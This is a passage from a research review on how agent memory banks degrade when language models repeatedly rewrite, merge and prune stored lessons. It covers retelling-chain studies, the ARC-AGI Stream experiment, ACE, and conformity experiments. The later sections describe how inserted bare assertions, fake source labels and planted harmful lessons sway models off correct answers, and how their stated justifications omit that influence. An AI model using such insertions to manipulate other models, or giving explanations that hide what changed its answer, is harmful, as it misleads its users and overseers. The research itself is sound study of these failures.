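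$$x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If the slope $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at $I/(1-s)$, which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. Suppose that after 50 steps, texts of 1,000 characters average 600 and texts of 200 characters average 440. Then $s$ is 0.2 and $I$ is 400, so the attractor is at 500 characters and has a strength of 0.8. After another 50 steps, the longer texts would average 520. With a slope near 1, the attractor would be weak and texts would keep most of their original differences.

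Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but this is a fairly weak result. A chain that produced a random length each time, whatever it started with, would have a slope near zero and so count as strongly attracted. A single line also can't represent two attractors. Both Llama models' positivity scores clustered around two values, and a fitted position could fall between them, where few texts end up. The method seems to work in the simpler cases, since estimates from the first ten steps predicted well where the chains stood after fifty.

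Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero and had the strongest attractors. The instruction "continue" led to stronger attraction than "take inspiration", which led to stronger attraction than "rephrase". A further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed confirmed that more freedom led to stronger attraction. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

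The first step often didn't predict the results of later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic writing than the smaller Llama model, but after nine steps the Llama chains were much less toxic than Mistral's. One good test of a consolidation prompt therefore may not show how the prompt will change the memory bank over a month of nightly runs.

Consolidation instructions also vary in how much freedom they leave the model. "Reorganise these notes and add insights" leaves far more than "remove exact duplicates", and these results suggest that it will pull entries more strongly towards the model's habitual forms. Merging entries probably adds to this effect. In the smaller story simulations by Perez and colleagues, ten agents repeatedly received each other's stories and were told to combine two of them. With each generation, the stories grew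 more alike and less like the original ones.

### Fidelity to the original facts

A retold text can keep its length and tone while every fact in it changes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tracked whether facts survived when small models translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each result into individual claims and checked them against the original.

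In the original version of one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the item had been translated into Thai and back ten times, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. After a hundred times, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion. The sum of money and the rock lasted best, though the currency changed from pounds to dollars.

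Translation chains through Thai lost facts fastest, and chains through French, German or Dutch lost them much more slowly. The models also lost facts when they only had to rephrase English text and preserve its full meaning, and this loss showed no clear sign of levelling off after 100 rounds.

A more restrictive prompt and a lower temperature, which reduces the randomness in a model's choice of words, each preserved more of the facts. At a temperature of almost zero, the French chains lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. The models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than the ones that maintain commercial memory banks, so the rates of loss probably don't carry over to those systems. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of social simulations with language models, provides some independent support for the effect of the prompt. It repeated a 15-agent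 telephone game whose original instructions asked for a message "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

Mohamed and colleagues treat the original text as correct, however, so a chain that preserved a false claim would get a perfect score. In a memory bank, careful copying likewise preserves whatever the agent first wrote, including its mistakes.

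### Hedges, confidence and competing arguments

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a more recent model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, which gives a better idea of current behaviour. They ran chains of 100 steps with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent", and repeated each chain 100 times.

One text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 marked details. On average, 8.8 of them remained at the end. Most of the lost details disappeared in the first 20 steps, and the article shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name survived in every chain, and the city council survived in half of them. Quotes, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within one to three steps.

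Ghafouri and Ferrara see a risk of "certainty inflation", in which a tentative claim is retold as fact. In the article, a councilman who voted against the plan says that its budget is likely to increase. But claims disappeared as quickly as hedges did, and only 1% of people who read the final versions could identify the councilman. The chains seem to have often dropped his objection altogether rather than making it sound more certain. With only two hedges in a single article, the experiment can't really distinguish dropping a claim from overstating its certainty.

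In another of their experiments, which measured confidence more thoroughly, cautious texts became more confident and emphatic ones less so, with no general rise. The experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners and weight, from very tentative to absurdly certain. Their confidence ratings started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and all ended close to 4.4, and 98.5% of the variance between versions disappeared.

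For a memory bank, this convergence may matter more than inflation would. An agent might store one entry as a guess ("the failures may come from the shared database") and another as a tested rule. If repeated rewriting gives both the same moderately confident tone, a later agent can't tell from the wording which one to trust. It would be safer to record how well each entry is supported outside the prose, for example in a separate field that the model isn't allowed to rewrite, or in citations like those Copilot stores.

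Human review may not catch the problem, because people rated the smoothed texts as more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, the final version of a tentative text about sweeteners scored 0.6 points higher than the original, and the final version of an emphatic one scored 0.9 points higher.

The chains also changed the form of the text. A balanced discussion of data privacy started with three perspectives, and on average fewer than one survived. The share of instructional language, such as "ensure" and "prioritize", nearly tripled, even though nobody had asked for advice. Numbered lists also appeared, which the original didn't have. This supports the suspicion that rewriting turns observations into rules, at least for one model and one text.

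Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested whether persuasive arguments survive retelling better than weaker ones. When a text contained four arguments about a policy, the two strong ones kept 25% of their key ideas on average and the two weak ones 14%. When each argument was retold alone, the difference was small for a housing policy and slightly reversed for a dispute about a campus speaker. The argument that inviting the speaker would hurt the university's reputation kept 38% of its ideas alone but only 15% when retold with the other three. Combining arguments in one text seemed to reduce how much survived of the weak ones more than the strong ones, but with eight arguments, that difference wasn't statistically significant.

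If the pattern holds, a sound but unexciting lesson may be safe in its own entry but at risk once a clean-up puts it in a paragraph with more compelling ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara call the process a "quality filter", which seems too generous because they chose the strong arguments for being persuasive to most people, and an argument that is weak by that standard can still be valid.

Their results on emotion don't fit easily with the negativity that Acerbi and Stubbersfield found. Gemini made angry, anxious and disgusted posts about a career change less negative, and after 100 steps only 4% of the disgusted posts still expressed mainly disgust. Anxiety remained the main emotion in 96% of the anxious posts, but the share fell to 27% after one further instruction to share the text with a human reader. The two studies measured different things, since a story can keep its bad events and lose its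 emotional tone. Still, the biases found in older models may not appear in newer ones, and an instruction about the audience can change a text's main emotion more than 100 retellings do.

### The pull towards what a model already believes

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that groups of language models discussing a conspiracy theory tended strongly toward the truth. This is evidence that memorable content doesn't generally beat the truth. The experiment simulated a discussion, so no original text was passed along. Ten agents running on GPT-3.5 each played a person with a given background and starting opinion. In each of 100 rounds, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its view. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a hoax, had a known answer.

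Opinions ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement) and started with an average of zero. The average fell to −1.33 when the claim under discussion was false and rose to 0.52 when it was true. Even a group in which everyone started out convinced that global warming is a hoax ended at −1.3. Agreement with a true claim came less easily, and a group that unanimously denied that warming is real moved only from −2 to −1.2.

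Chuang and colleagues had no human comparison group, but they point out that real people often resist the scientific consensus on such topics, which makes the agents poor stand-ins for them. GPT-4 and another model, Vicuna, showed similar trends. This is decent evidence that a language model won't simply keep whatever is most striking.

Agents that didn't interact, and only gave their opinion ten times, also moved towards the truth, so discussion didn't cause the shift. The model already had the answer from its training, and the effect of its assigned role faded. This limits how much the shift helps a memory bank.

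*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes this as a more general pull in newer models. It fitted standard equations of opinion change to groups of agents, and adding a bias specific to each model and topic improved their accuracy the most. Llama 3.1 agents followed this bias almost exclusively, while Qwen3 agents were the most influenced by their neighbours. Such a bias leads agents to the truth only on topics where training gave the model an accurate view.

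The factual pull should protect general knowledge in a memory bank fairly well, since training usually leads a model to the right answer on topics like climate change. But the entries most worth storing are often local exceptions that a model couldn't have learned from training data, such as payments tests that share a database in one company's code. The pull might even harm these entries. A model trained on many guides that recommend parallel tests may treat the note about `--serial` as an anomaly and rewrite it to be closer to the usual advice.

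### From retold stories to stored lessons

*The PIMMUR Principles* criticises telephone experiments, including the one by Perez and colleagues, because the agents merely paraphrase a text instead of absorbing it into a lasting memory. This is a serious objection to using the experiments as models of human rumour, but it is less serious here because a consolidation step does roughly the same thing, rewriting text that is already in the prompt.

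A bigger difference is that a retelling chain provides no feedback on whether the text is right. With a memory bank, failed commands can expose a bad entry, but they won't expose a missing exception until that exception comes up, and may never expose advice that works but wastes time.

Each model in a chain sees only the latest version, so it can't recover a detail that an earlier model dropped. Anthropic's dreaming can recover some details from session transcripts, but rewriting a memory bank from its own text alone is much closer to what happens in the chains. The same losses can occur in far fewer than a hundred rewrites, since both ChatGPT and Gemini discarded a great deal in their first few steps.

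Stories and news articles also have little in common with task lessons. A condition such as "if the tests share one database" determines when a lesson's advice is correct, whereas a hedge only indicates how sure the reader should be. None of these chains tracked such conditions. One might expect models to drop them as easily as other qualifying details, but models might also keep them because an instruction is useless without them. The ARC-AGI Stream experiment provides evidence from actual lessons.

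None of these experiments compared how memorability and correctness affect what an agent keeps in its own memory. A direct test would plant pairs of entries on the same question, one vivid and one dull, with the vivid entry wrong in half of the pairs and right in the rest. After several rounds of consolidation, the experimenter would count which entries remained. The test should be run both with and without a way for the agent to check the advice, because a preference for vivid entries that disappears when the agent can check them would need a very different remedy from one that persists.

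## The ARC-AGI Stream experiment: correct solutions rewritten into faulty lessons

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated rewriting affects task lessons. They had models turn correct puzzle solutions into lessons and rewrite those lessons many times, and measured how well the models solved puzzles with them. Because the solutions were correct, any fault in a lesson must come from writing or rewriting it. The paper appeared in May 2026, and a later revision added repeated runs and a test of which part of the updating makes the lessons worse.

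### Puzzles with known rules

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns each input grid into its output grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to new grids. In one puzzle, the rule is to keep only the shapes inside a rectangular frame and paint them all the same colour.

ARC-AGI Stream generates such puzzles by combining six families with seven skills. The family determines which shapes the rule picks out, such as the largest shape, shapes of a certain colour, or shapes inside a frame. The skill determines what happens to them, such as recolouring, shifting or mirroring. The model sees ten example pairs and writes a short program that must produce the right output for test grids. Because the experimenters know each puzzle's family, they can tell when a lesson has mixed up two families.

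The agent has one store for trajectories, which here are puzzles with their solutions, and another for written lessons. It can retain a trajectory, delete an entry, or consolidate trajectories into lessons. When it consolidates, it returns a complete new list of lessons, in which it can keep an old lesson unchanged, merge it with new material, or leave it out. Some agents had to consolidate at every step, some could choose whether to, and some could only retain and delete trajectories.

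### Worse at puzzles it had already solved

The main result comes from 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved without any memory. The model then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions provided, updating its lessons after each one. After ten passes, it solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body and figures put it at about 46%.) When the model instead consolidated all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved at least 18.

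The starting point of 100% probably exaggerates the fall, because puzzles chosen for having been solved will include some that were solved by luck. A later, more informative check used ten runs and the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory at least half the time. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten passes. Ten repeats of the 19-puzzle test also gave a smaller gap between the two ways of updating, with 70.0% for batched updates and 55.8% for one puzzle at a time.

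The average score fell only slightly after one pass, but results on individual puzzles changed a lot. Eleven of the 33 puzzles went unsolved in all ten runs, so the other 22 must have averaged about 83%. Without memory, those 22 can't have averaged more than 63%. The first round of lessons therefore helped considerably with two thirds of the puzzles and made the rest practically unsolvable. After ten passes, 13 puzzles went unsolved and the other 20 averaged about 64%, so most of the benefit was lost too.

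After ten passes, for example, one of the banks from the 19-puzzle test contained a single entry, which described how to find a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. This procedure works for some of the puzzles. But when GPT-5.4 applied it to a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every shape of one colour, it failed all ten test grids, which it had passed without memory.

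The solver's reliance on its memory is part of the problem. One prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce requires the solver to pick an existing strategy, and the only one available is this same frame procedure, word for word. If the 19-puzzle test used that prompt, the model wasn't free to ignore a lesson that plainly didn't fit. In another test, an automatic prompt optimiser raised accuracy with a degraded bank from 47.9% to 66.3%. Its final prompt instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the examples.

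Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the decline. Adding unrelated puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) lowered accuracy by less than four points.

### Agents in charge of their own memory

The fixed update procedure might be to blame, and a capable agent might do better if it could decide what to change. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran four newer models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their memories. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

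| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models' scores rose, peaked and then declined. Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory level, although the paper's caption says that every model fell to or below its no-memory level. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below theirs.

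Scores in a table like this tend to fall after their peak even if the memory hasn't changed, because the best of several noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. GPT-5.5's rise amounted to one extra puzzle, but GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each lost 11 puzzles from their peaks, which is harder to attribute to luck. The same caution applies to a wider comparison of seven published memory systems, all of which declined from their best score in at least one setting.

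### Separating deletion from rewriting

The most useful experiment in the revised paper varied what the model could see and change when it updated its lessons. GPT-5.4 received 400 puzzles with correct solutions, one at a time, and had to update its lessons after each. It then attempted new puzzles from the same families.

| What the model could do | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
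| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Without memory, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% on these puzzles. Even the default bank therefore helped slightly, but it lost most of the benefit the solutions could have provided.

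In terms of the Price equation, deletion is selection and rewriting is transformation. When the model could delete lessons as well as add them, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 64.0%, so its choices about what to remove were good on the whole. When it could also rewrite the lessons it kept, accuracy fell to 43.2%, below the 50.0% it had reached by only adding them. A developer who saw only the default result might have concluded that the model was keeping the wrong lessons and tightened the pruning rule, even though deletion had raised accuracy.

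The three middle figures have no error bars and may come from single runs. The default's scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over ten runs, so the rise from 43.2% to 50.0% could be due to chance. But the researchers also tried batches of eight puzzles and letting the model decide whether to consolidate. In all four combinations, adding deletion raised the final score by 4 to 14 points, and allowing rewriting as well lowered it by 11 to 24. This consistency makes the pattern fairly convincing.

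Hiding the old lessons from the model while it wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, from 50.0% to 70.0%. Existing lessons couldn't change in either version, so the difference must lie in the new lessons, which were worse when the model could see the old ones. An early mistake can therefore spread into new entries while the original stays the same, and this wouldn't show up in a count of how many old lessons survive unchanged. With batches of eight the effect reversed, perhaps because the model made far fewer updates and benefited from seeing where new material belonged. Hiding the old lessons is also impractical, because the model couldn't avoid duplicates. With batches of eight, the bank grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually no longer fitted in the prompt.

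Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. That is true compared with the version that adds and deletes lessons, but compared with the version that only adds them, rewriting did less damage than seeing the old lessons did. The effects interact, so the total loss can't be divided neatly between them.

Even the best bank of lessons scored 6.6 points below the raw trajectories. The paper attributes this gap to information lost when the model first writes a lesson, but much of it could simply come from replacing code with prose. The raw trajectories contained working code, and trajectories with the solutions in ordinary language scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best bank of lessons.

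The Price equation fits these results only loosely, because the experiment measured how well the solver did with the whole bank and didn't label every lesson as right or wrong before and after each update. Still, most of the harm here came from what the model wrote, and its choices about what to delete helped.

### How correct solutions became faulty lessons

The first kind of damage is misgrouping, in which the model combines puzzles with different rules into one lesson. GPT-5.4 wrote an entry for a puzzle about shapes inside a frame, but added instructions to find a matching shape outside the frame and then mark the centre of the inner shape with the outer shape's colour. The matching step belonged to another puzzle family and the marking step resembled one from a third, but no family in the experiment combined them.

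The model could tell the families apart. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually stored trajectories from all six, but this took 568 examples. An agent that has to write a lesson from every eight new examples must often generalise before it has seen enough to know which puzzles belong together. This may be why larger batches helped. With forced updates, the final score rose from 43.2% with one puzzle per batch to 59.0% with 32.

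Merging related puzzles can also remove useful parts of a lesson. In a 200-puzzle run, one lesson began as a procedure for keeping the shapes inside a frame and, in some puzzles, mirroring them. After several merges, recolouring had replaced mirroring in the lesson, and later shifting replaced recolouring. The core of the procedure survived almost word for word. An agent with the final version would have no warning that some of these puzzles require mirroring, although the bank had once contained exact instructions for it.

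A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it works, as when the invented note about `--serial` became a rule for every test. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, one entry advised that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. This is reasonable advice for boiling water but useless for freezing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found the same problem in lessons that agents wrote after single attempts. Broad lessons did more harm outside their proper scope than specific lessons did, and narrowing the conditions repaired many of the harmful lessons, which suggests that some of them contain good advice and only need their limits restored.

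The clearest evidence that one memory entry with poorly defined limits can do harm comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product matching a description. The system Agent Workflow Memory had turned 128 perfect shopping trips into eight general procedures. The eighth, for searches with no plausible match on the first page, was to go to the next page and keep looking "until a suitable item appears". It didn't define "suitable" or limit the search.

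Zhang and colleagues removed this one procedure and kept the other seven. GPT-5.4-mini went from 7 perfect purchases in 50 attempts to 14, and GPT-5-mini went from 18 to 23. These are single runs, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the agents' behaviour changed as expected. GPT-5.4-mini clicked to another page 421 times with the procedure in memory and 181 times without it. GPT-5-mini's page turns also fell by more than half.

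The model created the fault when it turned successful shopping trips into an open-ended instruction, and it didn't remove or repair the procedure in two more passes through the same trips. The bank doubled to 16 entries over those passes, mostly with near-repeats for particular kinds of product, while the harmful procedure remained unchanged. The source material consisted only of successful purchases, so it included no example of an agent turning pages until it ran out of time.

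Overfitting is the opposite problem, where a lesson fits the examples too closely. Models that repeatedly updated their memory on puzzles from one family still solved exact repeats but did badly on small variations. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, some lessons applied only to putting a particular mug in a particular cabinet. Such entries may be accurate but take up space that a more widely useful lesson could fill.

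A lesson's wording can also become vaguer when the stream of examples is narrow. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while seeing only one puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest shape. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. The last referred to "the maximum value of a derived per-object numeric attribute". This was still true of the puzzle, but it left out size, the one detail a solver needed.

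In a separate run, showing GPT-5.4 its failed programs alongside the successful ones introduced another type of error. The researchers hoped this would help it discard bad lessons, but it mistook a recurring bug for a deliberate technique and invented a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. Two of the five entries in the final bank described this rule, which none of the puzzles used.

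### Why overgeneral lessons may last

Vague and overgeneral entries were common in the older banks. After 200 rounds of updates in ALFWorld, 21 of 38 entries opened with nearly the same instruction, to always light the target with the desk lamp, though only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved looking at something under a lamp. In another run, the entry with the most votes began "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which gives an agent little help in deciding what to do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such entries survive because nothing contradicts them.

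Overgeneral lessons may last because they seem relevant everywhere, though the experiments didn't test this. If a bank has room for only a few entries, a lesson that appears to help with every task seems more worth keeping than one that helps with a sixth of them. The model's instructions also encourage general lessons. The ARC-AGI prompt includes an instruction to pick the "most reusable, distinct patterns", and the ScienceWorld prompt includes advice to keep narrow lessons only when the evidence strongly supports them. A model that follows these instructions has a content bias towards general lessons, whether or not they are correct.

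But the entry with the most votes already had 28 when it was still a concrete tip about how to examine one object using another. Later edits replaced the tip with general advice about planning and then with the near-tautology. The votes carried over each time, and by the end the entry had 99. So the appeal of its final wording can't explain its position. Old entries have usually been rewritten more than new ones, so if rewriting makes lessons vaguer, the survivors will tend to be vague even when vague lessons are no more likely to survive pruning.

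*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web summary of the work, offers an explanation of this kind. The model generates new text at every rewrite, and specific facts are the most likely to disappear because they are the hardest to predict. Repeated rewriting then makes each entry more like the model's generic version of a good lesson. This is close to Sperber's account of cultural attractors. Zhang's explanation fits the examples well, but the experiments didn't measure how predictable the lost details were.

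Some specific entries also lasted, including the frame procedure that took over the bank in the 19-puzzle test. The solver in these experiments generally had the whole bank in its prompt, so any preference for general entries must have taken effect when the model updated the bank. An experimenter could test whether generality itself helps an entry survive by starting with equal numbers of general and specific lessons, half of each correct, and letting the model delete entries but not rewrite them.

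### Small edits in ACE

Another research group, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), had already described part of this problem and proposed a remedy in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They use the term "brevity bias" for the tendency of automatic methods to settle on short, generic instructions. In one earlier study they cite, prompts for writing software tests kept converging on lines such as "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which leave out everything specific to the software.

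"Agentic Context Engineering" uses the term "context collapse" for a sudden loss of content when a model rewrites a large memory in full. Its example is a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites its entire memory after each task. The test used AppWorld, where agents complete errands in simulated apps such as email and payments. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory.

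Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in ALFWorld, where GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into a single ten-step procedure in one update. Three solvers of different sizes then each completed 6 to 13 fewer of the 48 tasks, though all of them still did better than with no memory.

*Agentic Context Engineering* addresses this problem with ACE, a system that stores lessons as separate numbered items. One model draws lessons from each attempt, and another writes only the additions. Ordinary software then inserts these into the bank, so no model has to reproduce the existing text. Each item carries counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful, and the software removes near-duplicates.

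With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%. A test on the easier half of the benchmark isolated the effect of the small edits. The agent averaged 53.3% without memory, 56.9% when ACE rewrote everything at each step, and 70.3% with small edits. Rewriting the whole memory therefore removed most of ACE's benefit. This agrees well with the ARC-AGI ablation, even though the tasks and models were different.

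The two papers disagree about whether lessons are better than the trajectories they come from. In ACE's own AppWorld test, filling the prompt with worked examples averaged 46.0%, far below ACE. Zhang and colleagues mostly found that trajectories did better. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory, 75% with ACE and 91% with all the trajectories in its prompt. On AppWorld, ACE was the best method for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 74% against 70% for the best set of trajectories. For the other three models, ACE did no better than having no memory unless it had access to correct answers.

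Part of the disagreement may come from what each paper used as a trajectory. The "raw" logs in the later paper's AppWorld test were prose summaries of single attempts, short enough for all 140 to fit in the prompt. The demonstrations in the ACE paper were probably much longer, and the researchers included only as many as would fit. If this difference matters, summarizing each attempt once may do little harm, and the damage begins when a model keeps merging and revising summaries of many attempts.

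ACE also preserves bad lessons as reliably as good ones. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, it raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it had the correct answers available as it worked. Without them, accuracy fell to 67.3%. Occasional errors did less damage. When the researchers added harmful lessons at every fifth step of a version with correct answers, accuracy still reached 76.1%.

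### Keeping the trajectories

When agents solving the ARC-AGI puzzles could choose what to store, they quickly filled their space for trajectories and wrote few lessons. Agents that could read only their trajectories did almost as well as those that could read both stores, while agents that could read only their lessons did no better than agents with no memory. In the ten-run results, agents that could choose whether to consolidate scored higher on single puzzles than agents that were forced to, but lower on batches of 8 and 32.

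These puzzles are unusually well suited to learning from raw trajectories. Each came with a short, correct program, and the test puzzles used the same families and skills, so the solver could often adapt code it had already seen. A coding agent's trajectory is usually far longer and may end in failure. Zhang and colleagues accept that storing ever more raw records won't work in the long term, but they argue for keeping the records and writing lessons more selectively.

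Written lessons can be useful. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 condensed 768 examples into ten entries in a single pass, and a mid-sized model completed 41 of 48 tasks with those entries, compared with 19 without memory. After 200 rounds of updates by the much weaker GPT-5-nano, the mid-sized model completed only 22. The weaker editor probably accounts for some of that loss, so entries written by a strong model may need protection from a cheaper model that maintains the memory overnight.

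The right amount of detail also depends on the model reading the memory and on the task. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) supports the concern raised in ACE about brevity and collapse, but adds that a weak model must receive less material. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports better results than ACE with memories of 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. Neither paper supports making every lesson as short as possible or keeping everything in the prompt.

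A system can store the full trajectories without loading them all each time. It could write a lesson from them for the task at hand and discard it afterwards, or keep the lesson with a link to its evidence. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) takes the second approach. Its prompt instructs the model to record which decision led to success, what happened next to show that the decision mattered, and when the lesson does and doesn't apply. For the page-turning procedure in WebShop, such a record would have included how many pages the successful shoppers turned before buying.

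## Majority and source experiments: when models defer to numbers or rank

In the ARC-AGI Stream experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote worse lessons when it could see the lessons already in its memory bank. Existing entries may sway a model because several of them agree, or because of who wrote them. Researchers usually study both effects as conformity, using prompts that show a model what other agents think before it answers.

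At least three effects can make a model change its answer in such a prompt. In informational conformity, the model treats the majority's view as evidence. If ten colleagues report that the tests share a database, they may well be right. In normative conformity, a person or model goes along with the group to gain acceptance or avoid conflict, without having learned anything. The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew this distinction for people in 1955. Third, a statement in the prompt may sway the model even when it isn't attributed to anyone. This third effect matters most for stored lessons, because a model that merges entries reads a lot of text and usually has no group to please.

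### Going along with the group

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested for normative conformity by asking whether a group of 20 should display a banana or an apple in a room, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, then reported that several colleagues wanted the other. The ballot was secret in one version, while in another everyone would see each member's name and vote. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both, so extra switching under the named ballot suggests social pressure.

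Four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but it switched much more once the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any of the conditions. Another version tested informational conformity by stating that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. Five of the six models switched more in that version.

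The 120 repetitions per condition provide less evidence than 120 independent trials would, because several models ran at a temperature of zero, where the same prompt gives nearly the same answer every time. The prompts also describe the social situation so explicitly that a model could just be writing what a person in that position would do.

Normative conformity is probably a minor concern in a nightly merge, because the model doesn't vote in front of peers who will remember its choice. It could matter more when several named agents share a memory bank, or when the model is told in the merge prompt that someone will grade the result.

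### The effect of text without a speaker

Most conformity prompts both name a speaker and state an answer, so they can't show which of the two influenced the model. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) separated them by deleting the speaker. The researchers tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, mostly about science, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question. The researchers then inserted six lines asserting whichever wrong answer the model had rated most likely, and asked again. They counted how often the model changed a correct answer.

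| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same line six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Six named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| Six members of a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

When the text had no named speaker, the models abandoned 84% as many correct answers as they did under pressure from the expert panel. Subtracting the 10.3% that changed after a simple request to double-check lowers this share only to 81%. Attributing the text to ordinary peers did not increase its effect.

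Even when the six lines gave the correct answer, the models dropped correct answers 25.7% of the time without a speaker and 15.7% of the time with the expert panel, so some of the changes come from instability. Against this stricter baseline, wrong lines raised the rate by 41 points without a speaker and by 64 points with the panel. About two thirds of the effect therefore remains without speakers, a somewhat smaller share than under the less strict baseline.

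The wording mattered little, since paraphrasing all six lines left the rate at 65.9%. Asserting an option that didn't exist, such as "E" when the choices ended at D, lowered it to 15.2%, so the models weren't just copying any letter. The result is less impressive outside multiple choice. Two of the models, answering freely, abandoned 75.4% of their correct answers after reading the bare assertions, but a simple request to double-check produced all but 26.5 points of that.

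More copies of a line didn't increase the pressure either. In a test of the same two models, a single bare line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. Hu and Qu suspect that many identical lines start to look like tampering. With differently named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one to 62.7% for six. "Repetition" is a slightly misleading name for the effect, because one confident sentence was enough. However, this test had no opposing lines. In the main experiment, the rate fell to 44.3% when three lines supported the right answer and three supported the wrong one.

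Most entries in a memory bank are bare assertions of this kind. For example, "Rerun the payments tests until they pass" usually reaches the merging model without an author. The experiment suggests that most of an assertion's influence doesn't come from having a speaker, so removing names or instructing the model to resist peer pressure would do little to weaken it. It also suggests that even one wrong entry could override a judgement the model would have got right by itself.

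It would also be hard to notice. After abandoning a correct answer, the models gave the new one an average probability of 0.92. When Hu and Qu asked them to justify changes made without a speaker, 95% of the explanations gave reasons about the question itself, and only 1.4% mentioned reconsidering. A merging model's account of why it kept one entry over another may therefore leave out what influenced it.

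These are small, older models, and size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. The largest of the three Qwen models was the most susceptible of the three, but Gemma 2 9B, the largest model in the experiment, was the least susceptible overall.

### Source labels on documents

Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference raised the rate in Hu and Qu's experiment to 80.4%, about the same as with the expert panel. The rate was 74.8% when the answer was attributed to an unknown webpage, and 67.7% even when it was attributed to a "corrupted log". If developers leave doubtful entries in the bank with a label such as "unreliable", the model may still follow them.

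In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact. The tables described invented people, buildings and organisations, so no model could know the answer from training. The researchers measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they added a source to each table. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either private individuals or social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

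That is a form of prestige bias, but it is not necessarily a mistake. A civil registry is a better source for a date of birth than an anonymous account. Follower counts are a weaker reason to prefer a source, but the models had little other evidence when two tables were equally plausible. Schuster and colleagues also found that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. They reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% with further training, but most developers who build a memory bank on someone else's model cannot do this.

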